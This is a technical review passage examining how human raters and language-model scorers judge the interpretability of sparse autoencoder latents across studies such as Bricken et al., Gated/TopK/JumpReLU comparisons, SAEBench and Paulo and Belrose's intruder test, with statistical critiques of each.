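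Bricken and colleagues compared neurons and latents with a third group, the latents of a dictionary trained on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. This makes their study a better test than one with only neurons and latents. Human raters favored the real model's latents over the shuffled model's, but the shuffled model's latents had the higher median score when Claude predicted activations.

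The team traced this to latents that respond to a single token. They counted a latent as single-token if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 examples from its top interval. The shuffled model had more of these latents, and they responded only to that token even at weak activations, so Claude could explain and predict them easily. Among the remaining latents, those from the real model scored higher than those from the shuffled model, which scored about as poorly as neurons.

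A dictionary can therefore have a higher median just because it contains more easy latents. Suppose single-token latents score about 0.85 and make up 70 percent of one dictionary and 20 percent of another. The other latents score 0.2 in the first dictionary and 0.5 in the second. The first has a median near 0.85 and the second a median near 0.5, although the second scores much higher on the harder latents.

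The human rater noticed the single-token latents, since the ratings for the shuffled model also fell into two groups, one at 0 and one well above it. The higher group still scored below the latents from the real model because the rubric gives points for promoted tokens that fit the interpretation, and in a shuffled model those tokens are arbitrary. A latent with no points for promoted tokens can score at most 11 out of 14. A person who had rated only the activations might have agreed with Claude. The shuffled model came last in Claude's test on promoted tokens, with a median of 50 percent, so what the rater was asked mattered here at least as much as whether the rater was a person or a model.

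This result shows that ranking dictionaries by how explainable their activations are can favor a dictionary that has learned about the text over one that has learned about the model.

### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries

Most comparisons between dictionaries involve much smaller differences. In 2024, several groups proposed new kinds of sparse autoencoder that rebuild a model's activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. They needed to check that this gain in accuracy did not make the latents less interpretable.

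In the standard design, which both Anthropic papers used, the penalty on total activation has the side effect of making active latents weaker than they should be. A Gated autoencoder decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the first decision. A TopK autoencoder keeps the K largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each latent i its own threshold θᵢ. If zᵢ is the latent's value before the threshold, its activation is

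fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The form of Gated autoencoder that Google DeepMind used is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU autoencoder and differs only in training. It would be surprising if either had far more interpretable latents than the other.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the Gated design with the standard one and used human raters to judge interpretability. Five raters judged 150 latents from dictionaries for Pythia-2.8B (five per dictionary), and seven judged 192 from dictionaries for Gemma-7B (eight per dictionary). The raters answered no, maybe or yes to whether each latent had an explanation, paying particular attention to its strongest activations. They did not know which design a latent came from.

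Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average when answers were counted as 0, 1 and 2, with a 90 percent interval from 0 to 0.26. The test of whether they were more interpretable gave a p-value of 0.06, and the paper concludes that the two designs are at least comparable. The sample was too small for a firmer answer. The 342 latents form 171 pairs, matched by rater, layer and position in the model, and the width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.08. The researchers would have needed about 390 pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.13 at the usual 5 percent threshold, and about 2,600 pairs for a difference of 0.05.

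Three months later, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used both human and model judgments to compare Gated, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. Five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 dictionaries, for a total of 405 ratings, or 135 per design. They saw examples from the whole activation range and said whether the latent mostly had a single meaning, again answering yes, maybe or no. The three designs got similar ratings. But with 135 ratings each, the margin of error on a difference in the share of "yes" answers is about 12 percentage points if the shares are near one half, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

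In the much larger automated comparison, Gemini Flash, a small and fast Google model, wrote explanations and simulated activations for 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries. The average simulation score rose slightly from Gated to JumpReLU, and apparently again from JumpReLU to TopK. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call the improvement "small but notable" and note that scores varied much more within each design than between designs. They also pooled dictionaries with very different numbers of active latents, which could affect the averages.

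These results don't show whether people and Gemini Flash rank the three designs in the same order. The human ratings give no clear order, and the differences in simulation score are small enough to be consistent with those ratings. The paper doesn't report a correlation between the ratings and the scores. Simulating the 405 latents that people had rated would have added less than 0.3 percent to the 154,000 simulations, and a correlation over 405 latents would have been fairly precise.

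A correlation over the 81 dictionaries would have been much less useful, because each had only five human ratings. Suppose the dictionaries' true average ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 2, and ratings within a dictionary have a standard deviation of 0.75. The reliability of a five-latent average is then only 0.08. Even a perfect automated score would correlate with these averages at no more than about 0.29, the square root of that reliability.

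The automated test also had a weakness, because Gemini Flash simulated activations on the same passages it had used to write the explanations, although it could no longer see the true values. An explanation that lists the active words in those passages could score well without applying to any other text. Bricken and colleagues had used separate examples for writing and testing explanations. Reusing the passages probably raises scores for all three designs, but it would favor a design whose latents are easier to describe with a list of words.

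Compared with Gated dictionaries, JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries have more latents that are active on over 10 percent of tokens, and these latents tend to be less interpretable. Neither the raters nor Gemini Flash were likely to pick up this difference, because such latents make up less than 0.06 percent of a dictionary, or fewer than 80 out of about 131,000. On average, a random sample of 135 latents would contain less than a tenth of one, and the 1,000 that Gemini Flash scored in each dictionary would include fewer than one. But someone reading the active latents on a given token would often see them, so an average over latents can miss a problem that matters in use.

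### Why a small difference is a harder test

A scorer can pass the test of latents against neurons even if it is poor at judging individual units. Suppose that, within each group, its scores correlate at only 0.3 with true interpretability. If the groups truly differ by D standard deviations, their average scores will differ by about 0.3 × D standard deviations of the score. Suppose also that the scorer has a slight bias, which lowers the better group's average by 0.05 standard deviations. With n units per group, the chance that the scorer puts the better group first is approximately

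Φ((0.3 × D − bias) × √(n/2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table gives this chance for a large difference and a small one.

| True difference (D) | Units per group | Chance of the right order, no bias | Chance of the right order, bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 58% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

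Comparing latents with neurons is like the comparison in the top row. Anthropic's rater gave latents a median of 12 and neurons a median of 0, and a scorer would need a severe bias to reverse a difference that large. The agreement in the two Anthropic papers is therefore evidence that the scores carry some information about interpretability, but a much worse scorer than Claude would probably have agreed with the human ratings too. *Jumping Ahead* includes a similarly easy test of Gemini Flash, using an untrained autoencoder with random weights. Its latents had markedly lower simulation scores than the trained dictionaries' latents, though their average was still clearly above zero.

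When the true difference between two groups is small, which group scores higher depends on how many units the scorer rates and whether it is biased. With 100 units per group, the order is close to random. Gemini Flash scored about 50,000 latents per design, which makes random error very small if we ignore differences between dictionaries of the same design. With that many latents, even a slight bias can decide the order. Single-token latents could plausibly cause such a bias, since designs may differ in how many they produce. The scoring pipeline's settings are another reason for caution, since later work found that they add variance.

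People can reveal a bias of this kind only if they rate enough latents to detect the small difference themselves. If two groups differ by 0.1 standard deviations, an 80 percent chance of detection requires over 1,200 ratings per group, even if every rating is perfectly accurate. Fewer ratings are needed if people and the scorer judge the same latents, which makes it possible to check whether the scorer is systematically harsher than people on one kind of latent. None of the four papers reports such a comparison. Paulo and Belrose's intruder test later supplied scores from a person and a model on the same latents, but not for competing designs. Comparisons between dictionaries have moved toward cheaper scoring tasks and larger samples, as in the public benchmark SAEBench. Neither change shows whether people would rank closely matched designs in the same order as the scorer does.

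## Detection and fuzzing scores and the benchmark built on them

Simulation is too expensive for dictionaries with millions of latents. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million latents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by detection or fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues later argued that the cheaper tasks are also a better test of an explanation, and compared the resulting scores with simulation and with human ratings. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark for sparse autoencoders, includes a version of detection and cites the human comparison in support. But its scorer, passages and way of counting correct answers differ from those used in that comparison.

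### An explanation as a classifier

Paulo and colleagues consider an explanation good if it lets a reader distinguish passages that activate a latent from passages that don't. A latent is inactive on nearly all text, so knowing when it is active matters more than knowing how strongly. They argue that a crude predictor that outputs the latent's average nonzero activation whenever the latent is active, and zero otherwise, would capture most of the variance in the latent's activation.

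This is easy to check. Suppose a latent is active on a share p of tokens, and its activations there have mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its total variance is p(1 − p)μ² + pσ², and the crude predictor captures the first term. The share of variance captured is therefore

(1 − p)μ² / [(1 − p)μ² + σ²]

For a rare latent, 1 − p is close to 1, so the share depends only on the ratio of σ to μ. If σ is half of μ, the predictor captures 80 percent of the variance, and if they are equal, it captures 50 percent. The claim holds for latents whose activations are fairly even in strength, but not for latents with many weak activations and a few very strong ones.

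The argument also counts against simulation scoring as researchers usually practice it. Top-and-random sampling puts most of the weight on the strongest activations, while Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating passages of any strength make up less than 0.01 percent of the relevant text. They instead test each explanation on 100 random non-activating passages and 100 activating ones, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution.

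Even on this test, explanations that are slightly too broad can score well. A scorer that accepts 90 percent of the active passages and 1 percent of the others classifies about 94.5 percent of the 200 correctly. But if the latent is active in one in 10,000 passages of ordinary text, fewer than one in 100 of the passages the scorer accepts there would activate it.

### Correlations among five scores

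Besides detection and fuzzing, Paulo and colleagues introduced two scores that don't require a model to answer questions. Surprisal scoring measures how much an explanation helps a language model predict a passage x:

v(x) = log p(x | explanation) − log p(x | "Various unrelated sentences")

A good explanation should raise v more on activating passages than on others. The score is the probability that a random activating passage has a higher v than a random non-activating one, so 0.5 is chance. Embedding scoring, the fastest of the five methods, replaces v with similarity. A small model converts the explanation and each passage into lists of numbers, and the score measures how reliably activating passages lie closer to the explanation than non-activating ones do.

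The researchers computed all five scores for 800 explanations of latents from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer for simulation, fuzzing and detection. The Spearman correlations were:

| | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

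A version of the comparison with 600 latents gives 0.70 for simulation and fuzzing and the same 0.44 for simulation and detection.

This pattern arises because simulation and fuzzing depend on identifying the active tokens, while embedding and surprisal depend on recognizing the kind of passage. Detection also concerns whole passages, but a scorer can use its knowledge of particular words to answer, which may be why detection correlates well with fuzzing too. One of the paper's examples is a latent for "plus" and similar connecting words, with a simulation score of 0.73 and an embedding score of 0.43. The simulator correctly identifies "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, but sentences containing "plus" can be about anything, so as whole passages they don't resemble the explanation.

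Fuzzing and detection scores disagree with simulation scores partly because the simulator makes mistakes. When Paulo and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Llama as the simulator for 100 latents, the correlation of simulation scores with fuzzing scores rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and with detection scores from 0.31 to 0.38. A fuzzing or detection score could therefore differ from the simulation score because it is a worse measure, because it measures something else, or because the simulator is weak.

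### The right token in the wrong context

The explanation about linking verbs, which scored much higher on fuzzing than on detection, is typical of explanations that name the right tokens but leave out the context. On detection, the scorer missed activating passages such as one beginning "This is needed because Magento". It also accepted inactive passages containing "is better in the long run" or "calls the research a technologic tour de force", which both fit the explanation. The explanation's detection score of 0.43 is worse than guessing, since the test used equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages.

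Detection reveals that an explanation omits a necessary context only if the token it names is common. If the tokens named in an explanation make up a share f of ordinary text, a random 32-token passage contains at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − (1 − f)³². This probability is 62 percent for a class of words that makes up 3 percent of text, so a scorer that follows the explanation will wrongly label most inactive passages as active. It is only 0.3 percent for a word that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, so an explanation that omits the context of a rare word can score high on both detection and fuzzing. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random passages can't show whether a latent responds to a token in general or only in a particular context, and suggest drawing harder examples from latents with similar directions.

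An explanation can score well on fuzzing without predicting exactly where a latent is active. The explanation for a latent that responds to web addresses with query parameters scores 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The simulator has to predict which part of the address is active, while the fuzzing scorer only has to recognize that the marked text is part of an address.

A fuzzing score also depends on where the wrongly marked items come from. For its *eleuther_fuzz* score, Neuronpedia, a public website of latents and explanations, uses non-activating passages with random tokens marked. The explanation "text about American football" got 0.50 when the wrong marks were in football sentences, but it could get a perfect score on Neuronpedia's items because the scorer could reject them by topic alone.

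### What the human raters did

Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations on their four-step scale, in 700 contexts altogether. The paper does not identify the raters, so we don't know whether they were interpretability researchers or hired annotators.

The table gives the Spearman correlation of each score with the ratings. The intervals are Fisher intervals for 81 explanations. The last column converts each correlation into the chance that the score and the raters rank two randomly chosen explanations in the same order, assuming roughly normal distributions.

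| Score | Correlation with ratings | Approximate 95% interval | Same order for a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.79 | 75% |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.72 | 71% |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.72 | 71% |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 | 62% |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.50 | 61% |

Detection agrees with people about as well as simulation does, at a small fraction of the cost. Fuzzing may agree better than either, but a test that allows for the correlations among the scores gives p-values of about 0.1 for both differences. There is much stronger evidence that all three agree with people better than embedding and surprisal do. Embedding and surprisal may still be useful for a quick first pass, but they are poor substitutes for a person's opinion of an explanation.

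Both 71 and 75 percent are well above the chance level of 50 percent, but the scores still put many pairs in the wrong order. Most pairs would be explanations of different latents, so these figures don't measure how often a score would pick the better of two explanations for the same latent.

The raters' task also differed from the scorer's. Raters judged how well an explanation fit a given context. The top rating was for explanations that describe the activation of the tokens, which makes sense only if raters knew which tokens were active. The detection scorer has to predict from the explanation whether the latent is active at all. Fuzzing is closer to the human task because the scorer sees marked tokens and judges whether they fit the explanation, which may partly explain its higher correlation.

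Raters and the detection scorer would probably both overrate explanations, such as "the word stop", that are too broad for a rare token. This shared error may have raised the correlation.

### Fourteen passages and a judge that always answers "no"

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs on eight measures. One measure is automated interpretability, for which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, explains and scores 1,000 latents from each autoencoder. To score a latent, the model reads the explanation and 14 shuffled passages, then predicts which passages activate the latent. Two of the passages have the strongest activations, two come from an importance-weighted sample, which favors stronger activations, and ten are random. The score is the accuracy of the predictions.

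If none of the random passages activates the latent, a judge that answers "no" every time is right on 10 of 14, or 71 percent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive ones, would give that judge 50 percent. The choice between the two measures can also reverse the order of two explanations, as in these invented cases:

| Judge's answers | Active passages found (of 4) | False alarms (of 10) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
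|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0 | 0 | 71% | 50% |
| With a narrow explanation | 2 | 0 | 86% | 75% |
| With a broad explanation | 4 | 3 | 79% | 85% |
| Always "yes" | 4 | 10 | 29% | 50% |

EleutherAI's 2024 fuzzing test had the same imbalance in the other direction, with 50 correctly marked passages and 20 wrongly marked ones, so a scorer that accepted every passage would have been right 71 percent of the time. EleutherAI found that its scorer failed badly on the wrongly marked passages, and therefore reported balanced accuracy. Karvonen and colleagues describe their score simply as accuracy, and they mention no correction for the imbalance and no instruction that would discourage a judge from answering "no" throughout.

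A capable judge may well answer "no" to everything when the explanation is vague or wrong, though not when it is clear. If it does, a latent that nobody can interpret scores about 0.71. A dictionary with an average of 0.80 would then be less than a third of the way from that floor to a perfect score, although 0.80 looks much better against a floor of 0.5.

The floor also varies between dictionaries. If a share q of random passages activates the latent, always answering "no" is right on 10(1 − q) of the 14 passages on average. With q at one third, the floor falls to 48 percent. When the number of active latents per token is fixed, latents in smaller dictionaries are active more often, which lowers the floor. With 80 active at a time, the average latent is active on about 2 percent of tokens in a dictionary of 4,000 and on about 0.12 percent in a dictionary of 65,000. Karvonen and colleagues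 found that automated interpretability scores generally rose with dictionary size, and they suggest that larger dictionaries have more interpretable latents. A higher floor could account for part of the rise in the benchmark. Their explanation may also be right, since Paulo and colleagues used equal numbers of active and inactive passages and still found somewhat higher scores for a larger dictionary.

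### From the validation to the benchmark

According to Karvonen and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues found that model and human judgments correlated "in this setting". The benchmark's task is closest to detection, so the relevant correlation is 0.59 rather than fuzzing's 0.69. Several parts of the setting also changed:

| | Paulo and colleagues' usual detection test | The benchmark |
|---|---|---|
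| Scorer | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Passages for writing the explanation | 40 from the whole activation range | Strongest activations and a sample weighted toward strong ones |
| Activating test passages | 100, spread evenly over the range | 2 strongest and 2 weighted toward strong ones |
| Other test passages | 100 non-activating | 10 random |

The change of scorer may matter least. Given the same explanations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B had median detection scores of 0.72, 0.74 and 0.70. EleutherAI had earlier found that scores from models of different sizes correlated. The benchmark uses one judge for all dictionaries, so a harsh judge would distort a ranking only if it scored some kinds of latent more harshly than others. GPT-4o-mini was not among the three scorers, and its agreement with people could be better or worse than Llama's.

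The choice of passages is a greater concern. For one latent in Paulo and colleagues' study, an explanation generated from only the strongest activations described buffers that separate or protect things. An explanation generated from the whole range also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy", and it scored 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.74 for the narrower one. A test with two top passages and two weighted toward strong activations is unlikely to include the weaker uses, so the two explanations might score nearly the same. People who rated the explanations against the whole range could reasonably prefer the fuller one.

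Fourteen passages also give a noisy score for a single latent. Paulo and colleagues' detection scores have an interquartile range of about 0.63 to 0.85, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.16. If their human comparison used the standard 200 passages and nothing else changed, cutting that to 14 would lower the expected correlation with human ratings from 0.59 to just under 0.5. This noise matters little for the benchmark's main purpose, because averaging over 1,000 latents removes nearly all of it. But people rated individual explanations, not dictionaries, so their ratings can't show whether the averages rank dictionaries as people would.

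Karvonen and colleagues warn that the automated measure may miss what researchers learn by examining latents by hand, and that such scores often don't distinguish between dictionary designs. A direct test of the benchmark's version would require people to judge the same latents as GPT-4o-mini, with enough latents from each of several dictionaries to compare the averages. Including passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the latent would also show whether GPT-4o-mini and the human raters detect when an explanation is too broad.

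## The odd-one-out test given to people and five language models

In Paulo and colleagues' comparison, people and the detection scorer did different tasks. Paulo and Belrose instead gave people and language models the same task on the same latents, with no explanation to read. The first version of their paper, from July 2025, covers 56 latents. The later version, published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*, covers 105 and changes one of the main findings.

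### Finding the intruder

The task, called word intrusion, comes from research on topic models, which sort the words in a collection of texts into topics. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) traces it to Chang and colleagues in 2009. A person sees the top words of one topic and one word from another, and tries to spot the intruder, which is easier if the other words have something in common. Researchers still use the task to check automated measures of topic quality. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026), for example, annotators look for one intruder among five words.

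Paulo and Belrose use passages of 32 tokens in place of single words, because many latents are active on several tokens in a passage. Each item has five passages. Four of them activate the latent, all from the same decile (tenth) of its activation strengths. The fifth is the intruder, which activates other latents but not this one. Marks show the active tokens in the four activating passages. In the intruder, a similar number of marks fall on random tokens. An item for a latent that responds to units of measurement might look like this, with invented passages that are shorter than the real ones:

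| | Passage | Marked token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They shipped ten tons of wheat | tons |
| 2 | The beam weighed 2000 kg | kg |
| 3 | She left her keys on the table | on |
| 4 | Dissolve 60 mg in water | mg |
| 5 | Loading the truck took six hours | hours |

The answer is the third passage, and guessing would find it 20 percent of the time. A latent's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles. If a rater recognizes the intruder in a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, the expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/5, so

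k = (accuracy − 0.2) / 0.8

An accuracy of 60 percent therefore means recognizing the intruder half of the time.

Because the four activating passages always have similar strength, a latent can score well even if its strong and weak activations have different meanings. A latent that is strongly active on French and weakly active on cooking terms could get a perfect score. Paulo and Belrose tested this with a variant in which all five passages activate the latent and the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength. They did not give this variant to people. When four passages came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51 percent of the time, so for many latents the weakest activations look different from the strongest.

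### Scores from people and from models

Paulo and Belrose took the latents from four TopK dictionaries they had trained on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They did the human part of the test themselves, usually with 10 to 20 items per latent. In the July version, they found the intruder 65 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent of the time when the passages came from the highest decile. The average over 105 latents is 64 percent, which is the score expected from recognizing the intruder in 55 percent of the items and guessing on the rest. A third of the latents scored above 80 percent, and one in seven scored below 30 percent.

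Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 50 items for each latent. The Spearman correlation between its scores and the human scores was 0.85 in the July version and is 0.83 in the later one. Paulo and Belrose also compared five models with people and with each other, giving the models 100 items per latent. The table gives Pearson correlations, and those between models are from the later version.

| | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | QwQ 32B | Gemini Flash 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
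|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, July 2025 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| People, later version | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | | | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| QwQ 32B | | | | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | | | | | 0.87 |

Inconsistencies in the later version limit how precisely we can read these numbers. Its table caption still gives 56 latents, although the text gives 105, and a few pairs appear twice with different values. The largest discrepancy is for Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ 32B, listed at both 0.89, which matches the July version, and 0.80.

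The small Llama model did much worse than the others. It found the intruder only 27 percent of the time, which means it recognized the intruder in about 9 percent of the items and got the rest of its correct answers by guessing. Its scores still help predict which latents people can interpret, but far less than the larger models' scores do. Claude's lead over Llama 3.1 70B is probably real, with a p-value of about 0.01 if the table covers all 105 latents.

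### Noise in the human scores

A human score based on 10 to 20 answers depends a good deal on luck. The standard error of a share p from n answers is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.12 for an accuracy of 0.65 over 15 answers. Paulo and Belrose also sorted the latents into five bins, each 20 percentage points wide, once by human score and once by Claude's, and compared the results. If people would get a latent right 70 percent of the time in the long run, their score from 15 answers would still fall outside the 60-to-80 bin about 43 percent of the time. Many of the mismatches between bins therefore probably come from the small number of human answers.

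This noise also limits how high the correlation can be. Given the shares of latents above 80 percent and below 30 percent, the human scores have a standard deviation of roughly 0.25, or a variance of about 0.063. With 15 answers per latent, random error accounts for about 0.012 of that variance, so the reliability of the human scores is about 0.81. Claude's scores, with 100 answers per latent, have a reliability of about 0.97. The limit is therefore √(0.81 × 0.97), or 0.89. Correcting Claude's observed correlation of 0.83 for this noise gives a correlation of about 0.94 between the underlying accuracies.

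By the same reasoning, the two raters' correlation of 0.87 on 40 latents is surprisingly high for scores based on three to five items each. If those latents were as varied as the larger set, scores from four items would have a reliability of only about 0.53. Two raters who answered different items should then have correlated at about that level, even if they found the same latents interpretable. The most likely explanation is that both raters answered the same items, so an obvious intruder would raise both scores and a misleading one would lower both. In that case, the 0.87 measures how similarly two people answer the same questions and overstates how well a few items measure a latent.

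On these 40 latents, Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. The difference has a p-value of about 0.001 on the standard test for two correlations that share a variable, though the test is only approximate here because scores from so few items are coarse. Claude seems to have agreed better with one author than with the other. A study with a single rater could have reported either figure, and the main comparison treats "human" as one evaluator. More raters, including people who did not help design the test, would show how much the 0.83 depends on who answered.

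### Which automated scores follow human accuracy

Paulo and Belrose also asked whether cheaper scores could predict how well people do on the intruder test. One of these, example embedding scoring, works like embedding scoring but with example passages in place of the explanation, so it needs no large language model. It takes its idea from forced-choice tests on image models. The researchers compare a new passage q with N activating passages eᵢ⁺ and N non-activating ones eᵢ⁻:

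D(q) = (1/N) × [Σᵢ cos(q, eᵢ⁺) − Σᵢ cos(q, eᵢ⁻)]

Here cos is the cosine similarity between two passages' lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The score is the probability that a new activating passage has a higher D than a new non-activating one, so chance performance is 0.5. Suppose an activating passage has an average similarity of 0.62 to the activating examples and 0.48 to the non-activating examples, for a D of 0.14. If a non-activating passage has averages of 0.50 and 0.47, its D is 0.03 and the pair is ranked correctly.

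The next table gives the Pearson correlation of each automated score with human accuracy on the intruder test, with Fisher confidence intervals based on the reported numbers of latents.

| Automated score | July 2025, 56 latents | 95% interval | Later version, 105 latents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a model | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.82 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.68 to 0.84 |
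| Detection | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.32 to 0.62 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.69 to 0.85 |

In the July results, intruder detection, which gives the model the same task as the people, agreed with people better than fuzzing did, with a p-value of about 0.01 after allowing for the correlation between the two scores. In the later version, intruder detection, fuzzing and example embedding agree with people almost equally well. The later version still concludes that example embedding agrees less well with people than a model's intruder score does, but its table no longer supports this.

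The drop in the fuzzing correlation from 0.84 to 0.75 is probably mostly due to a change of scorer. Paulo and Belrose don't name the model that did the fuzzing, but in July the correlation was the same as Claude's, while the later figure is close to Llama 3.1 70B's 0.76 and well below Claude's 0.83. If Llama did both tasks in the later version, its scores agreed with people about as well on fuzzing, which requires an explanation, as on intruder detection. Claude might do better on intruder detection than on fuzzing, but the later table doesn't show whether it does.

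Detection did much worse than fuzzing in both versions, and in the later one the p-value for the difference is far below 0.001. Assuming roughly normal distributions, a correlation of 0.48 means that detection scores and human scores put two random latents in the same order about 66 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for fuzzing. Detection had a higher correlation, 0.59, in Paulo and colleagues' earlier comparison, where people rated explanations. The intervals for the two correlations overlap, but a lower figure makes sense here because the human scores concern the latent itself, regardless of how well it has been explained. SAEBench's version of detection may therefore be a rather poor guide to whether a person could tell what activates a single latent.

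A bad explanation can lower both detection and fuzzing scores, so explanations are unlikely to be the main reason for the difference. The marks are a more likely reason. People saw marked tokens in the intruder test, and so did the models doing intruder detection and fuzzing, but detection has no marks. Results for example embedding fit this account. Without extra training, the later version's embedding model probably couldn't tell what the marks meant, and its scores correlated at 0.60 with detection but only 0.42 with people. Paulo and Belrose then trained it on marked passages for about 300 latents from another model, Pythia-160M. Its correlation with people rose to 0.78 and with fuzzing from 0.50 to 0.87, while its correlation with detection fell to 0.52.

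Scoring with the trained embedding model could take very little compute, but the model's training may limit where it works. Paulo and Belrose trained it only on latents with fuzzing and detection scores above 0.7, which language models could already explain. It transferred from Pythia to SmolLM2. Its scores also correlated with a language model's intruder scores at 0.84 on 50 latents from Gemma 2 9B and at 0.67 on 230 latents from Pythia, but nobody rated those latents by hand.

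### Marks and easy intruders

Marks show a reader which part of the passage matters, but they can also give the answer away. In the invented item about units of measurement, "on" is an unlikely word for a latent to respond to, so a rater might choose the third passage without noticing that the others contain units. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this effect using the intruder test on latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. Their passages were stretches of 33 amino acids, centered on the point where the latent is most active. When the intruder's marks were in random positions, a simple rule based only on the positions of the marks found the intruder 80 percent of the time, because the intruder's center was usually unmarked. When they instead gave the intruder a real pattern of marks from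 the latent under test, the rule's accuracy fell to 20.4 percent, about the same as guessing.

Paulo and Belrose's passages need not be centered in this way, so they may not contain this exact cue. But random marks could still look random to both people and models, particularly for latents that are active on runs of neighboring tokens. This would raise their agreement even if neither understood the latent. It could also raise fuzzing scores when the wrong marks are random, as they are on Neuronpedia. Repeating the human test with realistic marks on the intruder would show how much of the agreement depends on random marks being easy to spot.

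The intruder's content can also make an item too easy. In Jedryszek and Crook's test, a rule that compared only which amino acids were marked picked the intruder in 36.3 percent of 5,640 items, slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 34.3 percent. Claude's accuracy fell to 15.3 percent, no better than guessing, on 150 items where the intruder's most common marked amino acid was the same as in the other passages. Claude had found little in these latents beyond the identity of the amino acid. The prompt had told it to start from that identity, so other instructions might have led it to find more.

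The corresponding problem for text is an intruder that lacks the latent's usual word. For the latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", if four passages contain "don't stop" and the fifth is about gardening, a person or model can pick the intruder without noticing that "don't" matters. Both kinds of rater would probably also do very well on the latents that respond to single tokens in Bricken and colleagues' shuffled model. People and models can therefore agree closely on easy items while both missing the context that a latent depends on. Delphi, EleutherAI's software library for these methods, has an option for choosing non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones, which would make the test harder. Paulo and Belrose drew their intruders from passages that activate other latents and did not require them to resemble the passages that activate the latent being tested.

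### Why models give latents lower scores

People found most latents more interpretable than Claude did. Paulo and Belrose call this good news, because it suggests that models aren't finding convoluted patterns that people can't see. A model that used such patterns to spot intruders would give high scores to latents that no person understands, and the score would no longer measure interpretability as Paulo and Belrose define it.

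The average gap is weak evidence against hidden patterns, though. Suppose Claude detects a hidden pattern in a tenth of latents and scores 30 percentage points above people on those, but scores 15 points below people on the rest for unrelated reasons. Its average would be 10.5 points below the human average even though the hidden patterns are real.

Comparing scores latent by latent would be more informative, but there are too few human answers to do it. With 15 human answers and 50 from Claude per latent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 14 points. Claude would have to beat people by about 28 points on a latent before we could distinguish the gap from chance, and in a set of 105 latents, two or three would pass that mark by luck. It would be better to give people new items for the latents where Claude leads and see whether the lead persists. If it did,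 raters could read Claude's reasoning and check whether they could then see the pattern.

The high correlation between people and Claude supports the paper's conclusion better than the gap does. If hidden patterns were common, latents that people score near chance would get a wide range of scores from Claude, lowering the correlation. An underlying correlation of about 0.94 allows for some latents like this, but probably not many. This applies to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in 2024, and the much stronger models now available might detect patterns that it missed.

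The gap could have causes that have little to do with the latents. Each item was new to the model, while the human raters saw the same latent 10 to 20 times. Paulo and Belrose mixed the latents to reduce this effect, but a rater who had worked out a latent from one item could still recognize it in a later one. The raters had also designed the test and knew how they had chosen the intruders. People without this experience might score closer to Claude.

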